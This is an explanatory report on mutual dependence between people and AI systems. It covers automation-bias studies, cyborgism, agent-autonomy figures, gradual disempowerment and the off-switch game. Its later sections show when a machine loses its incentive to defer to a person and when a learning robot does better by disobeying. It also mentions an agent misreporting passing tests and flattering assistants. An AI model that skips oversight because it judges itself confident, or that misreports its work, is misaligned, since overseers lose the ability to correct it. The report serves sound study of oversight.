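# Human reliance on AI systems that depend on human input: when it is safe and how it affects judgement and control

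## How people and AI systems come to depend on each other

Many AI systems need people to set their goals, rate their answers during training, supply judgements they cannot make, correct their errors and approve their actions in advance. The same people often come to rely on the system for their own work, so that they and the system depend on each other. Psychologists and engineers studied similar arrangements long before language models existed, mostly in cockpits and control rooms, and much of the vocabulary comes from that research.

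A programmer asks a coding agent, a language model with tools for editing files and running commands, to move her company's customer records to a new database. The agent writes most of the code faster than she could, and after some months she rarely writes such code herself. But the agent cannot finish the job without her. She has to choose between two methods it proposes, provide a password it lacks, and approve the deletion of the old table.

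Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates how common each of these moments is in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. When the agent stopped on its own, it did so to offer a choice between approaches 35% of the time, to clarify a vague or incomplete request 13%, to ask for missing credentials or access 12%, and to get approval 11%. When people interrupted the agent, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction. A Claude model classified these stops and interruptions, and for privacy reasons nobody at Anthropic could check the conversations by hand, so the percentages are approximate.

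### What AI systems need from people

*Human input* here means anything an AI system needs from people to work or be corrected. There are five kinds, and each fails in a different way.

The most obvious thing people supply to a machine is a goal. A wrong goal can do harm even when the machine works as designed. In December 1995 the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757, descending towards Cali in Colombia, typed part of a beacon's code into the flight computer. A beacon at Bogotá, well behind the aircraft, had a similar code, and the computer listed it first. The crew selected it, and the aircraft began to turn towards Bogotá and flew into a mountain. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army, opens with this case.

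Preference ratings come earlier, in training. Developers ask people to score a model's answers and then adjust the model towards the answers that scored well, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The Axios article *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* lists this method among the main places where people enter the process. If the raters prefer a confident or flattering answer to a correct one, training pushes the model towards confidence and flattery. Bad ratings change the model itself, so they affect everyone who uses it, not just one job as a programmer's bad instruction does.

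AI systems also depend on people for judgements that require facts or values the systems lack. *A Better Way to Think About AI* (Autor and Manyika, 2025) describes a study of radiologists who worked with CheXpert, an AI tool for reading scans. The radiologists could draw on medical histories and conversations that the tool could not take in, but they often overrode the tool when its prediction was confident, and often gave up their own better reading when its prediction was uncertain. On average, access to the tool did not improve their performance, although the tool alone did better than two-thirds of radiologists.

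People correct an AI system's mistakes as it works. For example, a programmer might notice that an agent has read American dates as European ones, and tell it. If she misses the error, every later step builds on it.

Approvals come last, just before an action takes effect, and they fail as a check when people give them by reflex. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to run a command but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. The 97% alone is weak evidence of reflexive approval, since most commands are harmless. The gap between the two rates is stronger evidence, though a plan also gives users more to disagree with.

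### Reliance, dependence and automation

*Reliance* is acting on an AI system's output in a single decision. *Dependence* is a state in which one side can no longer do the work acceptably without the other. A programmer who accepts one suggested function relies on the agent. If she could no longer move the database without it, she depends on it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, draw a similar line between errors of judgement in particular instances and a lasting pattern of replacing one's own judgement and learning with the machine's processes. They add that either can arise without the other. A newcomer can accept a wrong answer on her first day, and an expert can depend on a tool for years while checking everything it produces.

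An AI system can also depend on a person who does not depend on it. For example, an agent may be unable to continue without a password from someone who could do the whole job herself in a few hours.

Autor and Manyika distinguish automation tools, such as dishwashers and automatic gearboxes, which work without oversight, from assistive tools, such as stethoscopes, which are useless without a skilled user. Either kind can be fine, but problems arise when a machine attempts a whole job that it cannot quite do, so that a person has to stand by as a fail-safe. In their view, such a machine is usually a poor assistant as well, because its designers didn't build it to work with people. Most of the arrangements relevant to this report are of this intermediate kind. People may still depend on a system that needs no human input, but the dependence is no longer mutual.

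The remaining terms are easiest to fix with the programmer in view:

- *Appropriate reliance* is following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. She keeps the agent's correct query and throws out the one that would lose half the records.
- *Overreliance* is accepting AI output that is wrong, as when she merges code with a security hole.
- *Underreliance* is rejecting output that is right. She rewrites by hand a function that was fine.
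- *Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own correct judgement or other evidence. The agent reports that every test passed, the log on her screen shows a failure, and she goes with the agent.
- *Complementarity* is people and AI together being more accurate than either alone. Say she finds 70 bugs in 100, the agent finds 80, and the two of them find 90.
- *Deskilling* is a fall in unassisted performance (how well she does with the agent switched off) that earlier use of AI has caused. A migration that once took her a morning now takes two days.
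- *Oversight* is monitoring an AI system and correcting or stopping it. She follows the agent's log and breaks in when it opens the wrong file.
- *Control* is the actual power to change or stop what the system does. If the agent can delete the table before she can reach the stop button, she is watching it without controlling it.

Appropriate reliance means accepting an AI system's good advice and rejecting its bad advice. It differs from trust, which is an attitude, and from a high rate of agreement with the system. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will score well but is only complying, because she hasn't shown that she can tell good advice from bad. The difference becomes visible when the system is wrong and she accepts its advice anyway.

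Oversight does not require a person to approve every step. In Anthropic's data, newer Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but the agent may also make more mistakes when it runs without approval, and the figures do not separate the two explanations.

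### Automation bias in the cockpit

Automation bias is the main reason putting a person in charge of a machine may achieve less than it seems to. It leads people to make omission errors, where they miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and commission errors, where they follow the machine despite contrary evidence available to them.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka used a simulated flight task to test whether people miss events that an automated aid doesn't announce and follow its instructions when they are wrong. Half of the 80 students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do; the others had only the gauges and a map. The aid stayed silent in 6 of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, and students without it missed 0.18. In six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted. Students followed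 it 3.92 times on average, although they knew that the gauges, unlike the aid, were always right.

People using the aid underestimated it, guessing that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%. Their low opinion of it did not protect them from its errors. They still did better overall than the group without the aid, with about 89 correct responses in 100 against 84. The aid improved performance on average but worsened it in the cases where the aid failed, which is a problem for anyone who judges such a system by its average.

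Pilots behaved much as the students did. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports a simulator study in which the crew-alert system displayed a false engine-fire message. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down on the message alone, although the experimenters had reminded them that five other fire indicators were available. Afterwards, they wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found complacency towards automation in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

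### Earlier ideas: symbiosis, irony, misuse

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) offered a hopeful view of mutual dependence before any of these experiments. It began with the fig tree, which needs an insect to pollinate it, and the insect, which needs the tree for food. Licklider wanted people and computers to work in a similarly close partnership. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and handle the very unlikely situations for which the machine had no routine. Computers would do the clerical work in between. When Licklider recorded his own working hours in 1957, he found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, through clerical tasks such as finding data and plotting graphs.

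He distinguished this partnership from systems that engineers had tried and failed to automate fully, in which the remaining people were there to help the machine. He also did not expect the partnership to last for ever, because he thought machines would probably overtake the human brain in most of its functions one day. It might last 10, 15 or 500 years.

Licklider's division of labour depends on people staying good at judging while machines do the supporting work. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, gave reasons to doubt that they would. The paper looked at industrial plants where automatic controls ran the process and a human operator stood by. Designers had automated whatever they could, which left the operator to watch the controls and take over when they failed.

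An operator who takes over from an automated system needs skills that decay without use. After a year of only watching, an expert may be a beginner again, and has to act when something is already wrong and the job is harder than usual. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also decays, because people build it up by acting and seeing what happens. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. The operator also lacks a feel for the current state of the process, which manual operators used to acquire by arriving up to half an hour before their shift.

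Watching is no easier, because even a motivated person cannot monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. It is also unclear how the operator could judge that the computer has made a wrong decision, since the company installed it because it makes better decisions than he does. Bainbridge called this monitoring an impossible task. Her last irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training that person.

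Her paper is a short argument about valves and autopilots, with few measurements, but the crash of Air France Flight 447 in June 2009 fits it. The airspeed sensors iced over, the autopilot switched itself off as designed, and the crew stalled an aircraft they could have flown. Autor and Manyika, following the historian David Mindell, attribute the crash partly to the pilots' lack of recent practice in flying by hand, but the crew also faced at least nineteen warning and caution messages, some of them inconsistent.

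Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, name three ways this can go wrong. *Misuse* is relying too much on automation, and *disuse* is neglecting it. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate without thinking about the people involved, whose job then becomes a by-product of the automation. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not step in when the navigation system failed. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers.

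False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and even an accurate alarm can produce many of them when faults are rare. Suppose a fault occurs in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and an alarm catches 99% of faults and goes off wrongly in only 1% of fault-free checks. In 100,000 checks, it will go off correctly 99 times and falsely 999 times. Operators who hear about ten false alarms for every real one soon start ignoring the alarm.

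People can rely too much or too little on the same kind of aid, depending on how they encounter it. Dzindolet and colleagues showed students photographs of terrain for three-quarters of a second each and asked whether a camouflaged soldier was in them. When the students saw a computer's answer before giving their own, they erred 27% of the time if the computer was wrong and 13% if it was right. Whether the computer was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable made no difference. In other experiments, the students answered before seeing the computer's answer, then chose whether their own answers or the computer's would decide a small reward. Of those who had learned that the computer was far more accurate than they were, 81% still chose their own. The comparison is loose because the two set-ups measured different choices, but it suggests that overreliance is not a fixed trait of the user.

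### The problem with needing people

A system that depends on human input is only as safe as that input, and using the system may make the input worse, possibly within a single session. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent, and each met one plainly dangerous command among routine permission requests. Testers who met it early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code, and Anthropic was arguing for a replacement for these prompts, so the rates may not apply to a programmer protecting her own database. Bainbridge would have predicted the decline.

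The replacement is an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic made it the default for most individual and team users in August 2026. The agent goes back to asking people after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. They will see fewer requests, a larger share of which will matter, and they will have had less practice at reading them. Judging whether such an arrangement is safe requires knowing both how good the human input is now and how a year of using the system will change it.

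## Whether an AI system that needs human steering is safer, and whether the need lasts

An AI system that needs a person to steer it seems safer than one that doesn't, because the work stops when the person stops steering. In 2023 two researchers who write as NicholasKees and janus based a research strategy called cyborgism on this idea. They wanted language models to speed up alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, but they thought that handing the work over to autonomous agents would help create the danger the research was meant to prevent. They proposed instead to leave the models incomplete and have a person supply what was missing.

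### The argument for leaving the model incomplete

Cyborgism relies on base models, which are language models trained only to continue a text. They have not had the further training that turns a model into an assistant like ChatGPT.

NicholasKees and janus named four things that a base model lacks. It lacks goal-directedness, since it continues a document in any likely direction and a small change of wording can change that direction completely. It lacks long-term coherence, partly because it can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and partly because its own mistakes become part of the text it continues, which makes further mistakes more likely. It has little grounding in the present, so someone has to type in today's date if it matters. It also lacks robustness, since its output varies widely between attempts and small errors build up until the text resembles nothing in the training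 data.

An engineer would normally try to fix an AI system that lacked stable goals, long-range plans, an accurate picture of its situation or dependable execution. But a system with all four is an autonomous agent, and NicholasKees and janus feared that such an agent would eventually take control from people. They also thought the assistant would not be much use until most of these defects were fixed, and by then a dangerous agent would be close.

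A person who steers an AI system makes up for what it lacks. She keeps track of the aim over weeks, knows the current facts, and discards faulty output. Some of the system's defects can also be useful. Variation in its output helps when she wants the best of fifty ideas, and a system that starts afresh each time doesn't share her habits of thought.

The claim about safety depends on what steering means. In this account, an agent is a mind whose preferences influence its train of thought at critical points, so that many small influences add up in one direction. A base model produces thoughts without this coordinated influence. If a person supplies all of it, only her preferences direct the work. A trained assistant adds a second set of preferences, and nobody can see clearly what they are.

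NicholasKees and janus acknowledged that it would be hard to keep AI systems dependent on human steering. They gave the example of a missile, whose designer can improve its shape and the way people aim it, but wind and vibration limit its accuracy until an onboard computer steers it. Most ways of making a tool more useful eventually involve letting it do some of the steering. Records of how a skilled person steers a model would also be good material for training a model to steer itself, and NicholasKees and janus expected people to be constantly tempted to use them that way.

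### Loom

Loom is an interface that janus built for writing with GPT-3, a base model from 2020. The user writes an opening, and the model generates several continuations, which she can view in parallel. She picks one, perhaps changes a word, and asks for the next batch, usually within a paragraph. Loom stores every continuation as a branch of a tree, so she can go back to an earlier fork and follow a different branch. If the text drifts off the subject, she prunes that branch.

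Janus sometimes generated fewer than five continuations at a fork and sometimes more than a hundred. The largest tree of continuations ran to about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch to about 300, or 3% of the text. Janus wrote very little by hand and found that selection alone could steer the text in almost any direction.

A person who chooses one of a model's eight suggested continuations supplies three bits of information, since $\log_2 8 = 3$. English carries roughly one bit per letter, so a paragraph of 500 letters holds a few hundred bits, and the model determines nearly all of the wording. The person may still control where the text goes, just as a driver who turns left at a junction supplies only one bit but decides which town she reaches. Either choice gives control only if the options lead to different places and the person choosing can tell which is which.

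The evidence that Loom helps research is mostly janus's own testimony. After about six months of intensive use, janus said that Loom had led to a much better understanding of language models, but that GPT-3 was still too weak to directly help much with alignment research.

### Who is steering

An early critic of cyborgism objected that nobody knows how to tell whether a person keeps control of the combined system she becomes part of. The person might be in control, the machine might be, or the pair might acquire a goal that neither had separately. A defender replied that this matters, and that the whole purpose of the research is to find systems in which the person stays fully in control. This is a reasonable research plan, but the defender has conceded the objection. Until someone can measure control over the combined system, nobody can show that it is safe.

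Another objection is that the model's output also influences the person steering it, as happened with Loom. While janus was guiding a story, one of its characters mentioned a "Loom Space". Janus had another character ask about it, and the model produced an operating manual for a "Loom of Time" that described its interface and advised its operators. Janus chose every branch of the story but had not planned a manual, and the text shaped janus's decision to build the tool.

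NicholasKees and janus pointed out that a base model predicts the next piece of text and doesn't give a worse prediction now in order to steer the text later. This is a good reason not to expect a hidden plan, but a weaker reason to expect no influence, because a text can change what its reader wants without anyone planning it. One user reported losing the sense of a barrier between his own thoughts and the generated text. Janus had noticed the same effect and had designed for it, but found that showing several alternatives on screen at once made each one less persuasive.

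### The human as the slow step

The most damaging objection is about speed. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a process. If a machine takes over a share $p$ of the work and does that share $s$ times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose a project used to take a person 100 hours, and a model now does 90 hours' worth of the work ten times as fast. The model's share takes 9 hours and the person's share still takes 10, so the project takes 19 hours, about 5.3 times as fast as before. Even if the model became infinitely fast, the project would still take 10 hours.

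| Share of the work the model does | Model 10 times as fast | Model 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

A better model adds almost no speed in the top row. Going much faster requires reducing the person's share of the work, which was supposed to keep the system safe. An agent that needs no human input and works 100 times as fast finishes the same project in one hour. One critic concluded that agents would win the competition and guessed that cyborgism would raise the rate of research by less than 50%. By Amdahl's law, handing over a third of the work can raise the rate by at most 50%.

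A supporter agreed that full autonomy would eventually win, but thought it was still open how far human-steered AI could go before then. The comparison with the one-hour agent also assumes that nobody needs to check the agent's output. If someone has to read the results before using them, reading them becomes the slowest step. Competition then favours whoever checks least, unless the missed errors cost more than checking would have.

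### What happened after 2023

Against the advice of cyborgism, developers trained base models into assistants and then gave the assistants tools, longer memory and the ability to carry out multi-step tasks. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern". By this it means a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take an experienced researcher a few days.

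According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI's agents still needed at least one human intervention in more than half of their successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over the previous six months. High-level planning was only a small part of the agents' work, which was mostly coding, running evaluations, watching experiments and fixing infrastructure.

The figure comes from OpenAI and is hard to interpret. An intervention could be a one-word go-ahead or a correction that kept the task from failing. The figure covers only successful tasks, so it leaves out any where the agent failed and a person had to start again. It also averages over six months in which the agents were improving, so the current rate may be lower.

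OpenAI's other numbers measure activity. Gear Live (2026) reports that agents logged about 3.1 workdays for every eight hours a person worked, which makes the human share about a quarter of the combined time. OpenAI warned that such data are easy to measure but hard to interpret, and that research overall probably won't speed up as much as they suggest.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The company used its own models to rate the work, and Claude was still under human supervision when it led. Even so, a rise of that size in six months is a sign that the need for human direction in this kind of work is falling quickly.

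Amdahl's law also applies in practice. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic, which the company itself describes as a case of the law. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, as described in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), says the company's AI research is significantly faster than it would be without AI, but not yet twice as fast. If research is 1.8 times as fast, a project still takes 56% of its old time, even though Claude writes a large majority of the code. Most of that time must go to steps that Claude has barely sped up. Review is one of them, and waiting for experiments to run is probably another.

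Anthropic expects people to keep control of direction for now. The Decoder reports that the company thinks it is heading towards a future in which companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Each person would then have at most one hour for work that takes a hundred hours today, or six minutes in the larger case. They could set goals and look at a few results, but could not check most of what the AI agents did.

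How long people remain necessary depends partly on how reliable the work has to be. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of how task length affects an agent's chance of success. The data fit a model of exponential decay, in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. Under that model, an agent that completes half of its eight-hour tasks would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about seven minutes. Work that can tolerate frequent failures may therefore stop needing people years before work that has to be highly reliable.

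Margondai and colleagues also list areas where people keep an advantage, such as long projects, new kinds of problem and knowing when they are wrong. This list resembles the 2023 list of what base models lacked. However, most of the supporting tests date from 2023 to 2025, and the review notes that the advantage has been shrinking on one benchmark after another. Margondai and colleagues expect people to contribute more by specifying tasks, verifying results and overseeing the work. So far they find this shift in experiments but hardly at all in labour-market data.

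OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision. OpenAI says it will work under human supervision. Both can be true, because a company can keep supervising a system that no longer needs supervision to work. A base model stops without a person because it cannot do the work alone, but a capable agent stops only if its developers have made it stop. They can require approval for certain actions, or try to build a system that has its own reason to defer to people, as in the off-switch game. Either safeguard slows the work, so it lasts only as long as developers accept the delay.

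The need for human steering is therefore real but temporary evidence that an AI system is safe. This evidence should count for less if the supplier is working to remove the need, as the leading suppliers have announced they are doing.

### When institutions stop needing people

Dependence on human work may protect whole societies in the same way. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to run them, and that this protection fades as AI replaces human work. This can happen even if no AI system seeks power and each one does exactly what its user asks.

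The argument begins with the observation that these institutions mostly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will. People keep them that way explicitly, through actions such as voting, striking and boycotting, and implicitly, because the institutions depend on their labour and thought. The implicit influence is hard to notice because nobody has seen a society without it.

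AI then becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in most roles. Companies and governments that insist on human involvement fall behind those that don't. As people are needed less, they lose both kinds of influence. A strike puts no pressure on an employer who can run the factory without the strikers. Where an institution already rewards something harmful, AI systems may pursue it more effectively than people did. Losses in one area worsen losses in others, until people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps not even enough to secure food and shelter.

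In the economy, wages connect the need for human work to what gets produced. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to paying for labour. Most people can buy coffee because someone needs their work and pays them for it. If AI does that work instead, the money goes elsewhere and production shifts to match. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete, so good wages in the early years would not mean that later wages were safe. People may also stop training for jobs that they expect AI to take, which leaves fewer people able to do them and strengthens the case for using AI.

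States depend on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. A government can't treat the population too badly if its army comes from that population and might refuse to fire. Automated weapons and surveillance would weaken this check. The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income. Such states depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. But this isn't inevitable, since Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy.

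Culture has a similar safeguard. An ideology that destroys the people who hold it usually dies with them, which limits how harmful a lasting ideology can be. If AI systems can produce and spread ideas by themselves, an ideology could survive without human followers.

The state could solve the income problem by taxing AI companies and giving the money to everyone, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because each attempt to protect people in one area relies more heavily on institutions that are themselves under pressure. They propose measures such as tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

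### Whether people would really lose control

The most detailed criticism comes from Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes written after a couple of days with the paper. He accepts that wages would disappear but argues that people would still own capital, which AI systems could invest for them. If AI systems earned money of their own, governments could tax it. In his view, this would concentrate wealth among the people who own most of the capital, but it would not take power away from everyone.

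Defenders of the argument reply that ownership depends on the state to enforce it. Someone who can still work will recover from losing her savings, but someone who lives entirely on capital may not. Money can also belong to a person in name only. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has very little say in what it collects or how the government spends it. Another participant in the debate pointed out that British kings lost their power partly through violence. Charles I was executed, and later monarchs gave way knowing what might happen if they didn't. On that reading, the history fits a violent seizure of power better than a gradual one.

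Davidson also doubts that the leaders of large states and AI companies would let themselves lose control, because there are few of them, they could ask truthful AI advisers what was coming, and they would have strong reasons to cooperate. The reply is that an institution's AI systems will probably follow the institution's interests rather than those of whoever nominally runs it. Leaders may also accept a bargain that keeps them rich and powerful for their lifetimes and leaves the rest to their AI systems, and any who refuse may lose to competitors who accept.

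Much of this disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Davidson means systems that serve identifiable people and tell them the truth, while his critics expect systems that serve companies and ministries, as most employees do now. He guesses that a scenario in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. But he agrees that market forces could disempower most people without anyone plotting it, so the two sides predict much the same outcome for citizens without capital or public office.

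Davidson thinks the threat is most plausible if AI systems are slightly misaligned but do not seek power. People might prefer assistants that flatter them and play down long-term risks, companies would supply what sold, and each year fewer users would want to hear anything different. He suspects that this slight misalignment would not last, because very large numbers of AI systems would be working on alignment and would either solve it or turn out to be much worse than they seemed.

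He also questions whether losing control to AI is always bad. People can be selfish and incompetent, and he thinks a well-aligned system might look after their interests better than they do. On this view, handing over decisions is a mistake only if the system is worse at making them or serves someone else. The argument is fair but incomplete, because a person who has handed over her decisions will have trouble noticing if either condition becomes true later.

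A slow process should at least leave time to respond, and Davidson suggests postponing most of the work until the problem is clearer and better AI can help. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit lists leaving the matter to future AI as one of the ways people avoid thinking about it. That explains why someone might hold the view, but it doesn't show that the view is wrong. The original argument gives a better answer, that the means of responding are among the things people lose.

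In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that the argument includes only feedback that makes things worse and shows society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, often before what they fear has happened. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to fail, and fear of advanced AI could likewise cause upheaval before the technology is ready. Jedlička concludes that many futures other than a steady decline are possible.

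History supports his view that resistance is likely. But much of the resistance that worked did so because someone needed the people resisting, as workers, taxpayers or soldiers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people lose some of that leverage with every role AI takes over, so the same protest would achieve more early on than later.

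## When an AI system has a reason to defer to a person

A person has some leverage over an AI system that cannot work without her. A system that could do the whole job alone may still have a reason to let her overrule it if she has information it lacks about what it should do. The off-switch game is a small mathematical model of when this reason exists and how strong it is. Both depend on how good her decisions are, so the reason can disappear if using the system makes them worse.

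A robot that has to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, even if it has no instinct for survival, because it cannot fetch the coffee once someone has switched it off. The same is true of almost any fixed goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) responds to this older worry with a model of a robot that tries to do what a particular person wants. The robot is unsure what that is, and the person cannot write it down completely.

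This is an example of an *assistance game*, a model in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows. The machine has to learn the goal by watching and interacting with her. An older name for the idea is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

### Why waiting never loses against a rational person

Suppose a coding agent is considering whether to delete an old table. Call the value of the deletion to the programmer $U$, which is positive if she would want it and negative if she wouldn't. The agent doesn't know $U$, but it has beliefs about how likely each value is. It has three options:

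- It can act at once, which yields $U$.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can tell her what it intends to do and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, which yields $U$, or switches it off, which yields 0.

If the agent decides alone, the best it can expect is the larger of $E[U]$ (the average value of acting, given its beliefs) and 0. If it waits, and she is rational and knows what she wants, she allows the deletion when $U$ is positive and blocks it when $U$ is negative. Waiting therefore yields $\max(U, 0)$. This is never less than $U$ and never less than 0, whatever $U$ turns out to be, so its average cannot be less than either alternative:

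$$E[\max(U,0)] \ \ge\ \max(E[U],\,0)$$

The *incentive to defer*, written $\Delta$, is the value of waiting minus the value of the machine's best choice alone. If $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$, then

$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)\,U] - \max(E[U],\,0)$$

If the person is rational, $\Delta$ is never negative. It is positive whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad, even if the probability that it is good is 99%. The same reasoning explains why free information never makes a decision worse on average.

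The argument works only if her answer depends on $U$. If she pressed the switch at random, the average value of waiting would lie between 0 and the average value of acting, so waiting could not be better than both.

### What happens when the person makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so showing the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible. In their calculations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mainly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows any pattern of errors, which makes it possible to work out simple cases by hand.

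Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability $p$ and −10 otherwise, and the person makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. If the machine waits, a good action goes ahead with probability $p(1-e)$ and a bad one with probability $(1-p)e$. Waiting is therefore worth

$$10p(1-e) - 10(1-p)e = 10(p-e)$$

Acting at once is worth $10p - 10(1-p) = 10(2p-1)$. When $p$ is above 0.5, this is better than switching off, so the incentive to defer is

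$$\Delta = 10(p-e) - 10(2p-1) = 10(1-p-e)$$

A machine that acts alone is wrong with probability $1-p$, so it has a reason to defer only if the person's error rate, $e$, is lower than that. At $p = 0.6$ it defers only if $e$ is below 0.4, and at $p = 0.9$ only if $e$ is below 0.1.

| Chance that the action is good | Person never errs | Errs 5% of the time | Errs 20% of the time | Errs 40% of the time |
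|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −1.9 | −3.9 |

A machine also has more reason to ask a person when a bad action would do more harm. If $p = 0.9$ and the person errs 20% of the time, asking lowers the machine's expected payoff by 1 when a bad action loses 10, the same amount a good one gains, but raises it by 2.2 when a bad action loses 50.

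People also tend to make one kind of mistake more than the other. Someone who approves everything never blocks a good action and never stops a bad one. Waiting for her gives the same result as acting, so a machine that would otherwise act has an incentive of exactly zero, and the slightest cost of asking is enough to make it go ahead without her. More generally, if she blocks a share $b$ of bad actions and a share $g$ of good ones, the incentive for $p$ above 0.5 is

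$$\Delta = 10\,[(1-p)\,b - p\,g]$$

With equal stakes, this is positive only if more than half of the actions she blocks are bad. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, $b$ was about 0.17 early in a session and 0.05 late. If the testers also blocked 1% of harmless commands, and 90% of commands were harmless, then with these stakes $\Delta$ would fall from 0.08 to −0.04 over a session.

### How reliance removes the reason to defer

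Reliance on the machine can reduce its incentive to defer. A programmer who has lost skill makes more mistakes of both kinds, which raises $e$. If she stops paying attention, she may block almost nothing, and the incentive approaches zero. Later sections examine how much AI use increases human error.

An agent also has nothing to gain by deferring to a person, however attentive and skilled, if everything she knows about the situation comes from the agent. Suppose she knows only what the agent's summary told her about the deletion. She will approve when the summary makes the deletion look good, which is when the agent would have acted anyway. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. If the person's information is an exact or noisy copy of the agent's, the agent can do as well as possible without ever waiting for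 her.

The incentive to defer also shrinks as the machine becomes more confident. With a person who errs 20% of the time, it falls from 2 to −1 as $p$ rises from 0.6 to 0.9. If the confidence is justified, the machine should act alone, because deferring would make the result worse on average. But if the machine estimates $p$ at 0.9 when it is really 0.6, it acts alone, which yields 2 on average, when waiting would have yielded 4.

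A machine that is completely certain has a reason to defer to a person only if that person never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a version of the problem in which the person first communicates her preferences and the machine estimates them. If she is not perfectly rational, the machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

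Designers cannot solve this by making the machine less confident than its evidence justifies, because it would then ask for human input too often or propose the wrong actions. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

### A machine that learns what people want

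In the basic game the machine makes one decision. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, model a person who gives a robot orders over many rounds. The robot uses the orders to estimate what she wants, then takes the action that best fits its estimate, even if that means disobeying. They prove that always obeying is best only if she never gives a wrong order. Otherwise, a robot with an accurate model of her does better by sometimes disobeying. It obeys less as it learns, until it follows an order only when it would have chosen the same action itself.

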